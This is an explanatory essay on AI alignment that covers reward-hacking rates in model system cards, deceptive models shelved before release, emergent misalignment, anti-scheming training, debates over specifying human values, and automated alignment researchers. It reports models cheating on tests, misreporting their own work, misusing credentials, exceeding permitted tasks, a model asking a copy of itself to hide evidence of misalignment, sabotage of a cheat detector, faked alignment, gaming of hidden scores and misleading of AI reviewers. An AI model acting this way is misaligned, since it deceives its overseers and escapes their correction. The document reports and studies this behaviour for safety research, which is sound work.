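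The audits are good evidence that careful people overlook faults in objectives, even when the objectives are programs that a computer can run. But the audits probably make writing a good test look harder than it is. Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and never meant them to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

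### Cheating rates across Claude models

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each Claude model. Some include coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so a model can pass only by reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and All Things How, a technology site, give the following rates for models from 2026.

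| Model | Cheating with no special prompt | Cheating with a prompt against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

Of the three models, Mythos Preview was the most capable and cheated least without a prompt against cheating, but Opus 4.7 responded better to the prompt. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the prompt lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

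Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains the longest comparison, covering every model since Opus 4.6. Its rates come from training, where rewarding a successful cheat encourages more cheating. On a large group of coding environments, previous models earned reward by cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 0.06%. Newer models also misreported their own work less often than Opus 4.6. In environments shared by all the models, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

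By these measures, cheating has become rarer as Claude models have become more capable. But attempts to cheat are far more common than successes. On environments that Mythos 5.1 shares with the most recent earlier models, a classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. The low rate of rewarded cheating may therefore be due in large part to environments that are good at preventing it.

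The training environments changed from one model to the next, and Anthropic warns that this may explain some of the differences. For example, in a fixed set of older environments, a classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing passwords or other credentials. Over its full training mix, which included newer environments, the rate was 0.43%, counting attempts that the model abandoned.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models, and they leave out any cheating missed by the judge, which was another Claude model. Anthropic does publish unflattering results and corrections. Anthropic (2025) revised the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to correct its figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered a web-research score from 74.72% to 74.01% after better detection found nine more unintended solutions.

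Cheating rates also reveal little about how a model cheats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a multiple-choice accounting question on which the model calculated $3,300, which was not among the options. It guessed that the answer key listed about $3,600 and presented that as the result of its calculation. Its private reasoning shows that it left out a subtotal because the subtotal would have exposed the mismatch. A grader who checked only the chosen letter would have missed the misreported calculation.

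### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The trend at OpenAI looks less encouraging. The company told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deceive or get round restrictions at a higher rate, and in September it shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

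The same model was better at complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. A program that draws up nursing rotas could face the same problem when only an agency nurse can fill the last gap and the manager hasn't approved the cost. If its objective rewards complete rotas and gives no credit for asking permission, the program will book the nurse.

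The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original news report didn't name. Without the names or scores, outsiders can't tell how large the decline was. Astra is a clear counterexample to the idea that more capable models are automatically better aligned, but it doesn't show that greater capability caused the decline. OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause.

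Cases like this also attract far more attention than improvements do. Two months earlier, Claude Opus 5 had done better than the less capable Opus 4.8 on most measures in Anthropic's automated alignment tests, but this received much less publicity. The most widely reported case of the year came in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was a serious failure, but a single incident can't show how often such failures happen or whether they are becoming more common.

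### Repairing flawed objectives

A developer who discovers a flaw in an objective can often fix it, so one bad result doesn't permanently rule the objective out. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some tasks started at a login screen but supplied no password. Models that guessed common passwords did better, so the training rewarded guessing. In a separate test on tasks without this flaw, every released Claude model tried to get past the login screen in every attempt. Mythos 5.1 took more serious measures in about 20% of attempts.

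The company then audited all its computer-use environments and found that around half either rewarded hacking or allowed it. It removed the flawed environments from future training until it could repair them, and added new ones that discourage hacking. These changes came too late to explain the low cheating rates of Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic tested new environments for exploitable flaws before using them, but the older models it tested with were too weak to find some of the hacks. It also failed to recheck old environments after improving its tests. An objective that seems adequate under a weak search can therefore fail under a stronger one, as happened with the larger agents on Pan and colleagues' simulated motorway.

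More search can also help repair flawed objectives. Anthropic found that weaker models discovered more of the hacks when they had much more computing time and suitable instructions. OpenAI says that better models have made faults in benchmarks easier to find. But someone still has to decide what counts as a fault. In complex computer tasks, Anthropic's classifiers often couldn't tell whether an unexpected action was a hack or a legitimate solution.

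OpenAI plans to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. That could work, but the new rewards will also depend on what the graders can detect. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. The incidents OpenAI shared included the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if a future model shows much less misbehaviour, because the model may have learned to avoid detection. Checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a release.

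## Whether language models already know human values and act on them

An AI system that hides its cheating probably has some knowledge of what people would object to, although nobody programmed that knowledge into it. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the model good at predicting the next word in a large collection of human writing. This objective is easy to compute because a program only has to compare the model's prediction with the actual next word.

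To predict text well, the model has to learn a lot about what people value. For example, "worried" is a better guess than "delighted" after "She had worked eleven nights in a row, and her colleagues were". The training text also includes complaints, apologies and advice columns, in which people explain what they wanted and where they went wrong. These explanations may supply some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone does not provide. Developers have therefore already done value-model search on a huge scale, and researchers can test the result.

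### Larger models and moral dilemmas

If more search helps, larger models should agree with people more. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested this with 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model decided whom a self-driving car should spare in 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto measured how strongly nine factors, such as age, species and the number of people, influenced each model's choices, and compared the results with those for people in the Moral Machine experiment.

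The distance between models and people was proportional to model size to the power −0.10. Ten times as many parameters cut it by about 21%, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer to people, especially small ones. More computing therefore helped both in training and in answering, though slowly. Size explained only about half of the variation between models. Larger models also usually train on more text, so the result doesn't separate the effect of computing from that of data.

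Even a perfect match wouldn't be ideal, because the model would share the respondents' bias towards high-status people.

### Predicting what is socially acceptable

The most impressive agreement between language models and people is about everyday manners. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. A group of 555 Americans each rated a selection of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the models had to predict the average rating for every scenario.

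| Model | Average error in points | Participants further from the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings. GPT-5's explained 91% but were slightly further from the actual averages. The comparison with participants favors the models, because participants gave their own opinions rather than guessing the average. A participant who likes dogs in bars but knows that most people disapprove of them counts as inaccurate. The study still shows that a model can learn a community's unwritten rules from text alone, at least for the United States.

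The remaining errors matter more for a search. Participants gave reading in church 6.4 points, presumably thinking of hymns and prayers, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, though it is a fairly considerate way to talk there. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between their errors. If the errors are of similar size, averaging the four models would reduce the typical error by only about a fifth, compared with half if the errors were independent. A developer therefore can't expect to get rid of such mistakes by adding more models of the same kind.

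### Where the agreement breaks down

A high correlation can overstate how closely a model agrees with people. Suppose people rate three actions 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9. The correlation is perfect, but the model exaggerates the differences fourfold. It would still choose the best of the three, but it could choose badly when weighing a small, certain harm against a large, unlikely one.

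According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared how two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, and 940 people rated 60 situations. The models' ratings were highly correlated with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

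Small changes in wording can also weaken the agreement between people and models. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people and models gave almost identical ratings to a published set of moral scenarios. After the researchers reworded the scenarios, the correlation was considerably weaker, because the new wording affected people and models differently. The models may have seen the original scenarios in training, which would make the first result less impressive. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and current models may do better.

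Even when a model's moral judgments match people's, it may attribute the behaviour to different motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models rated the doctor's character and motives on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows how much the ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud.

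| Rating | 125 people | Five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acting from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated a doctor more favorably for speaking up. But people also became more suspicious that the doctor wanted to harm a colleague, and they didn't rate the doctor as kinder, as every model did. In four of the five models, a hostile motive also lowered ratings of the doctor's character less than it did among people. A hospital that used such a model to assess complaints might trust malicious complaints too readily. Wu and Dreher can't say why the models differ, and some comparisons are uncertain because the models often gave the highest possible rating.

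*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that many language models also confuse moral value with economic value. People's moral ratings for a set of sentences had almost no correlation with the economic value of what the sentences described, but many models gave higher economic ratings to things they rated as more moral. The correlations ranged from 0.24 for Mistral-Small to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B. A program that used such ratings to weigh kindness against cost would count the kindness twice, once in the moral rating and again in the economic one.

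Most tests wouldn't reveal these problems. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. So there is strong evidence that models can predict ordinary verdicts, but much weaker evidence that they would handle unfamiliar cases as people would.

### Barnett's argument about specification

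Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, whose owner can't state a safe wish, helped persuade many readers that specifying human values would be very hard. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models show that specifying these values is easier than Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger expected. He accepts that all three thought a superintelligence would understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

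Barnett's argument concerns the "value identification problem", which is to produce a function that people can use to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A system that understood human values would not be enough, because it might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 answers when someone asks, and Barnett thinks its answers are nearly as good as an average person's. A developer could ask a later model to score outcomes and use those scores as the objective.

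Barnett supports his history with quotations. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early. A year after his original post, Barnett restated his main point more simply, saying that language models usually do what people mean and don't cause disasters by following instructions as literally as the broom did.

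Yudkowsky answered Barnett in October 2024 in comments under his own essay, repeating that the essay was about the complexity of what an AI would need to value, not what it could predict. He thought the task would be too hard even with a perfect device for scoring outcomes, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular thing. The device would also have to exist physically. If it were a person pressing a button, an AI that wanted high scores might drug the person or take over the button.

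Barnett replied that his point was only about specifying an objective, so the difficulty of getting a system to adopt one didn't refute it. He also expects supervisors to stay in control, because he thinks checking work is generally easier than doing it and people can use tools that have no goals of their own to help them check.

Others in the discussion asked why complexity should matter. One argued that an AI is unlikely to end up with complex values unless its developers know how to steer it towards them. Another pointed out that the same is true of fairly simple values. If a set of values takes 100 bits to write down, a random 100-bit string would match it about once in 2^100 tries, so making the values simpler would hardly help. The outcome depends on how well developers can steer training, and training already produces very complex functions.

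Barnett is right that these researchers described specification as a difficult problem in its own right, and language models have clearly made some of it easier. How much easier depends on how hard the machine will search. A model that judges about as well as a person is good enough for an assistant that handles everyday requests. A search over plans would expose the model to billions of unusual candidates and select those it overrates, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's, because Yudkowsky's essay refers only to the judgements a person would make. But Armstrong's marketing worlds would fool human judges too, so human-level judgement may be too weak an objective for a very powerful search, whatever Yudkowsky meant.

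Two systems from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra, also complicate Barnett's restatement. Both went beyond what people had asked or allowed, but their behaviour doesn't look much like that of Mickey's broom, which had no way of knowing better.

### Petersen's argument that a superintelligence would become ethical

Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently good reasoner would adopt ethical goals by itself. Petersen (2016) argues for this in detail in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starting from assumptions that Nick Bostrom, who is much more pessimistic, accepts.

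His example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is unclear whether that includes staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the paper into more paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn the details of its final goal.

This leads to a puzzle that Petersen traces to David Hume. A machine can learn that mining is a good way to get metal, because it can check whether mining produces metal. But to learn that its final goal is mistaken, it would need another standard to check that goal against, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen replies that the machine could use coherence, or how well its goals and beliefs fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.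 For instance, when Scrooge comes to value company over money, people see this as an improvement rather than an arbitrary switch.

Petersen next argues that a coherent machine has to cooperate with its future self, or it will keep undoing its own plans. But software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a successor that shares its goals. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the machine's predecessors, its designers. The machine should interpret its goal in light of what they wanted, which was presumably paperclips that hold paper together. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so the machine eventually tries to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

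If this is correct, a faster reasoner would also be more ethical. The main objection is that goals can be perfectly coherent and still be dreadful. Allan Gibbard's example, which Petersen acknowledges, is a coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. Caligula could plan ahead, cooperate with his future self and learn every fact about his victims without finding a reason to stop. A search for coherence has to start from some set of goals, and different starting points can lead to different coherent results.

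Petersen's answer depends on extending a machine's concern for its successors back to its designers, which is the weakest part of the argument. A machine has a practical reason to care about its successors, because they will carry out its plans, but this reason doesn't apply to its predecessors, whose work is done. People know what their grandparents hoped for them and often choose something else. Petersen also admits that the argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to program exactly, such as making a precisely defined piece of metal.

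Petersen gives his conclusion only about a 30% chance of being true, because it depends on several plausible claims all being true. Six independent claims, each with an 82% chance of being true, would together have about a 30% chance. Even a 30% chance would be important, but nobody should build a superintelligence on those odds, and Petersen recommends proceeding very carefully.

### Small changes in training that alter behaviour broadly

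Further training determines much of how a model acts, whatever it knows about values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

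In a second version of the training data, users asked for the same insecure code but said it was for a computer security class, and the bad behaviour did not spread. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from what the request implied about the assistant's conduct. This suggests that the model had learned a general distinction between decent and malicious behaviour, and that training on one kind of malice shifted it towards others. A model can use knowledge of human values to violate them consistently as well as to respect them.

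Reward hacking can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it planned in its private reasoning to appear aligned.

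After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave on more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

These results make a flawed objective look worse than the earlier experiments did. A stronger search is more likely to find a flaw in a programming test, and rewarding the model for exploiting that flaw may change its behavior everywhere else. But the model in Anthropic's experiment had help discovering the cheats, so the figures don't show how often this happens in normal training.

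Training can also improve behaviour broadly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught two OpenAI models to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. One principle forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

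A thirtyfold reduction is impressive, and the principles took only a few sentences to write because the models already understood words like "deception". But part of the improvement may come from the models recognising tests. They often remarked in their private reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the remaining failures were serious. So developers can now influence which values a model acts on, out of those it knows, but they can't yet be sure how it will behave when it believes nobody is checking.

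### Whose values the models match

The written principles in that experiment were uncontroversial, since few people want an assistant that deceives them, but other principles are harder to choose. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into the technical question of how to get a system to follow values reliably and the normative question of which values it should follow.

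He doesn't think the two are completely separate. Reinforcement learning maximises a total reward, so it fits naturally with utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total happiness. It fits less well with rights, which forbid some actions even when those actions would increase the total. A developer who postpones the normative question may therefore choose a method that already favours one answer.

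Learning values from data still requires someone to choose whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who are cruel or fanatical. Gabriel points out that a description of what people do or believe can't establish what they ought to do, because they may all be mistaken.

Measurements show that models favour some groups. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues compared a GPT model's answers with survey data from 65 countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a range of models against the World Values Survey and surveys by the Pew Research Center. Some, such as a Gemma model, agreed well with local moral views in many countries. Several large Llama models had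 correlations near or below zero, so greater size evidently didn't guarantee a match.

Better data could probably reduce these gaps. A model might then predict what people in different countries would say about a dilemma, but it would still need a rule for what to do when they disagree.

### Why search can't choose between principles

Suppose two managers disagree about nursing rotas. One wants the highest total satisfaction, and the other wants the least satisfied nurse to be as satisfied as possible. They agree about all the facts, including how satisfied, out of 10, each of three nurses would be with each rota.

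| Rota | Nurse 1 | Nurse 2 | Nurse 3 | Total | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| R | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 | 6 |
| S | 10 | 9 | 3 | 22 | 3 |
| T | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 7 |

A slow computer finds only rotas P and Q, so the managers disagree. A faster one also finds R, which both prefer, and this settles the dispute. Search can help in this way because many quarrels exist only because nobody has thought of a better option. But when the computer has checked every possible rota, it has also found S and T. The first manager now wants S, the second wants T, and there are no more rotas to check. The managers could ask the computer to score their two principles, but they would first have to agree on how to score them.

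Gabriel expects such disagreements to last. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he notes that reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, and that even someone who discovered the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by argument and evidence. Building that theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs could all accept.

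One possibility is to start from what people already agree on. Human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, for different reasons in each. They are most widely accepted as prohibitions, such as a ban on physical violence, but prohibitions don't specify which goals a machine should pursue. Rights to healthcare or education would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it means. A review of 84 sets of AI guidelines found five common principles, including fairness and privacy, but their meanings differed considerably between documents. The largest share of the guidelines came from companies, and Africa and South America were underrepresented.

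Another possibility is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and subject to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. His third proposal is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

The nurses could use a version of the veil by choosing between the two managers' rules before anyone knows who will be Nurse 3. They might still disagree, because some are more willing than others to risk a bad rota for the chance of a very good one. They could then vote, with a limit on how bad anyone's rota may be and a date for reconsidering the rule. This would give the computer an objective that the losing side has some reason to accept, though it wouldn't show which manager was right about fairness.

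The date for reconsidering matters because people's views and circumstances change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. A faster computer could help by predicting how each proposed rule would affect the nurses, as long as they can still change the rule after living with it for a few months.

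## Using AI researchers to search for alignment methods

Once people have agreed on what an AI system should do, someone still has to work out how to build it. Design search would leave much of that work to computers. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an early version called evolutionary selection. According to *Superintelligence 20*, another summary from the reading group on the book, the idea is that humans evolved to have values that humans find desirable, so selecting digital agents with desirable values might not be too hard.

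Bostrom objects that a powerful search may find agents that satisfy the formal criterion but aren't what people meant by it. A hospital that bred scheduling programs to minimise complaints from nurses might get considerate programs, or ones that give the worst shifts to anyone who complains. Human evolution is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because it shaped both human values and the people who approve of them. Selecting agents on a computer would not shape the people who judge the agents' values.

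In 2026, researchers tried a much less blind search, in which AI agents read the literature, propose training methods and test them.

### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a trial conducted through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The trial covered ten alignment failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, AI agents had to improve a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

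Four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the code trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and code, so they could build on each other's work. The rules forbade them to train on benchmark data or to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

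Each benchmark score was the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. If a model was honest 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. A method that scored 80%, 80% and 10% on three benchmarks would score 40% overall, although the ordinary average is 57%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

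The agents raised the score for all ten failures, but by very different amounts. Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap for deception. In one run on sycophancy, they closed 29.4%.

### Results on unseen tests

A method can raise a score without fixing the underlying behaviour, so Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

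This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements. It also shows that their success depended heavily on the people who wrote the objective, since their methods didn't generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what an AI company might do. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt produced a model that scored 65% on Petri using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was now optimising the Petri score directly, so Petri no longer served as an unseen test. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment.

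The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits this qualification from its title. The qualification matters because if nobody has noticed a failure, there is no benchmark for it and the agents have nothing to improve. Some failures may also appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower than half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

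### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could use AI to find papers and write up their proposals, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it in the same way.

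The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. For deception, the best human idea closed 20% of the gap. On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had to submit their ideas without running an experiment. The agents could see what had failed and try again. With the same chance, the humans might have done much better, though at $150 an hour they would have cost far more than the agents, which cost about $4. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so part of its lead may be luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation in the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high.

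In another test, agents started from the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But agents in both groups had read the survey of the literature, so they still relied on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on the same published approach. The agents closed 20.7% of the gap in a run without the survey and 29.4% in a run with it, though a single run of each kind is weak evidence.

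### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic announced an earlier trial in April, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The trial used a stand-in for the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors. A small model labels the training data, making many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes.

Suppose the small model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the larger one would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the larger model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered three quarters of the difference, for a score of 0.75. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in total.

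The agents developed their methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues then tried two of these methods on maths and programming. One worked on both and the other only on maths. They also tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but the result is still a reason not to assume that success with small models will carry over to large ones.

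A month before that announcement, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described in *A3* an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with harmful requests).

### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the agents' ideas were ways to get a high score without solving the problem. In the trial by Wen and colleagues, agents could submit answers as often as they liked but saw only the overall score. They worked out some of the hidden correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could do well without learning anything from the weak teacher. On programming questions, they ran the programs to see which worked.

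None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers blocked some, the agents found new ones. The shortcuts in maths and programming even worked on separate, harder questions that were supposed to show whether a method generalised. A test on new data can't expose a shortcut if the new data contain the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues had stricter rules and checked every run for cheating afterwards. They found it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the AI reviewer (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). None of the methods they reported as their best came from cheating they detected. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent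 might manipulate the evaluation itself.

### Research questions without a score

Much of research is deciding what to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on this kind of work by giving it the central questions of two unpublished papers. They asked researchers who had written those papers to grade its answers as if reviewing for a conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that predicts from tables of data is given unfamiliar data.

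The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits per project, and extra money for experiments. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken software and ran hundreds of experiments, needing human help with only one software bug. The authors were impressed by this, but they gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers harshly criticized its conclusions, and it responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both projects ended with more than half the model budget unspent, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have helped.

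Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approaches. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

The successful agents in Chen and colleagues' trial also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that those agents could quickly see from a score which ideas to abandon. On the open-ended questions, the agent had to judge for itself whether an idea had failed or the experiment had been too weak to test it, and it often judged badly.

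### Is checking research easier than producing it?

AI researchers wouldn't need good judgement if people could reliably recognise good work. Jan Leike, one of Wen's co-authors, and Paul Christiano have both argued that checking alignment research is easier than producing it. The experience of Wen and colleagues so far partly supports this. They say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. But they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

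The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment noticed many of the weaknesses that the human experts criticised, even though the agents couldn't fix them. This suggests that checking was easier than fixing there too. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Checking has to be very accurate when good ideas are rare. Suppose one proposed training method in a hundred works, and a review accepts 90% of the methods that work and 5% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 90 good methods and 495 bad ones, so only 15% of the accepted methods work. A search that is a hundred times faster produces a hundred times as many of both, so the share stays at 15%. A second review with the same error rates would raise the share to about 77%, but only if its errors were independent of the first review's, and it wouldn't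 help if the same persuasive argument misled the reviewers both times.

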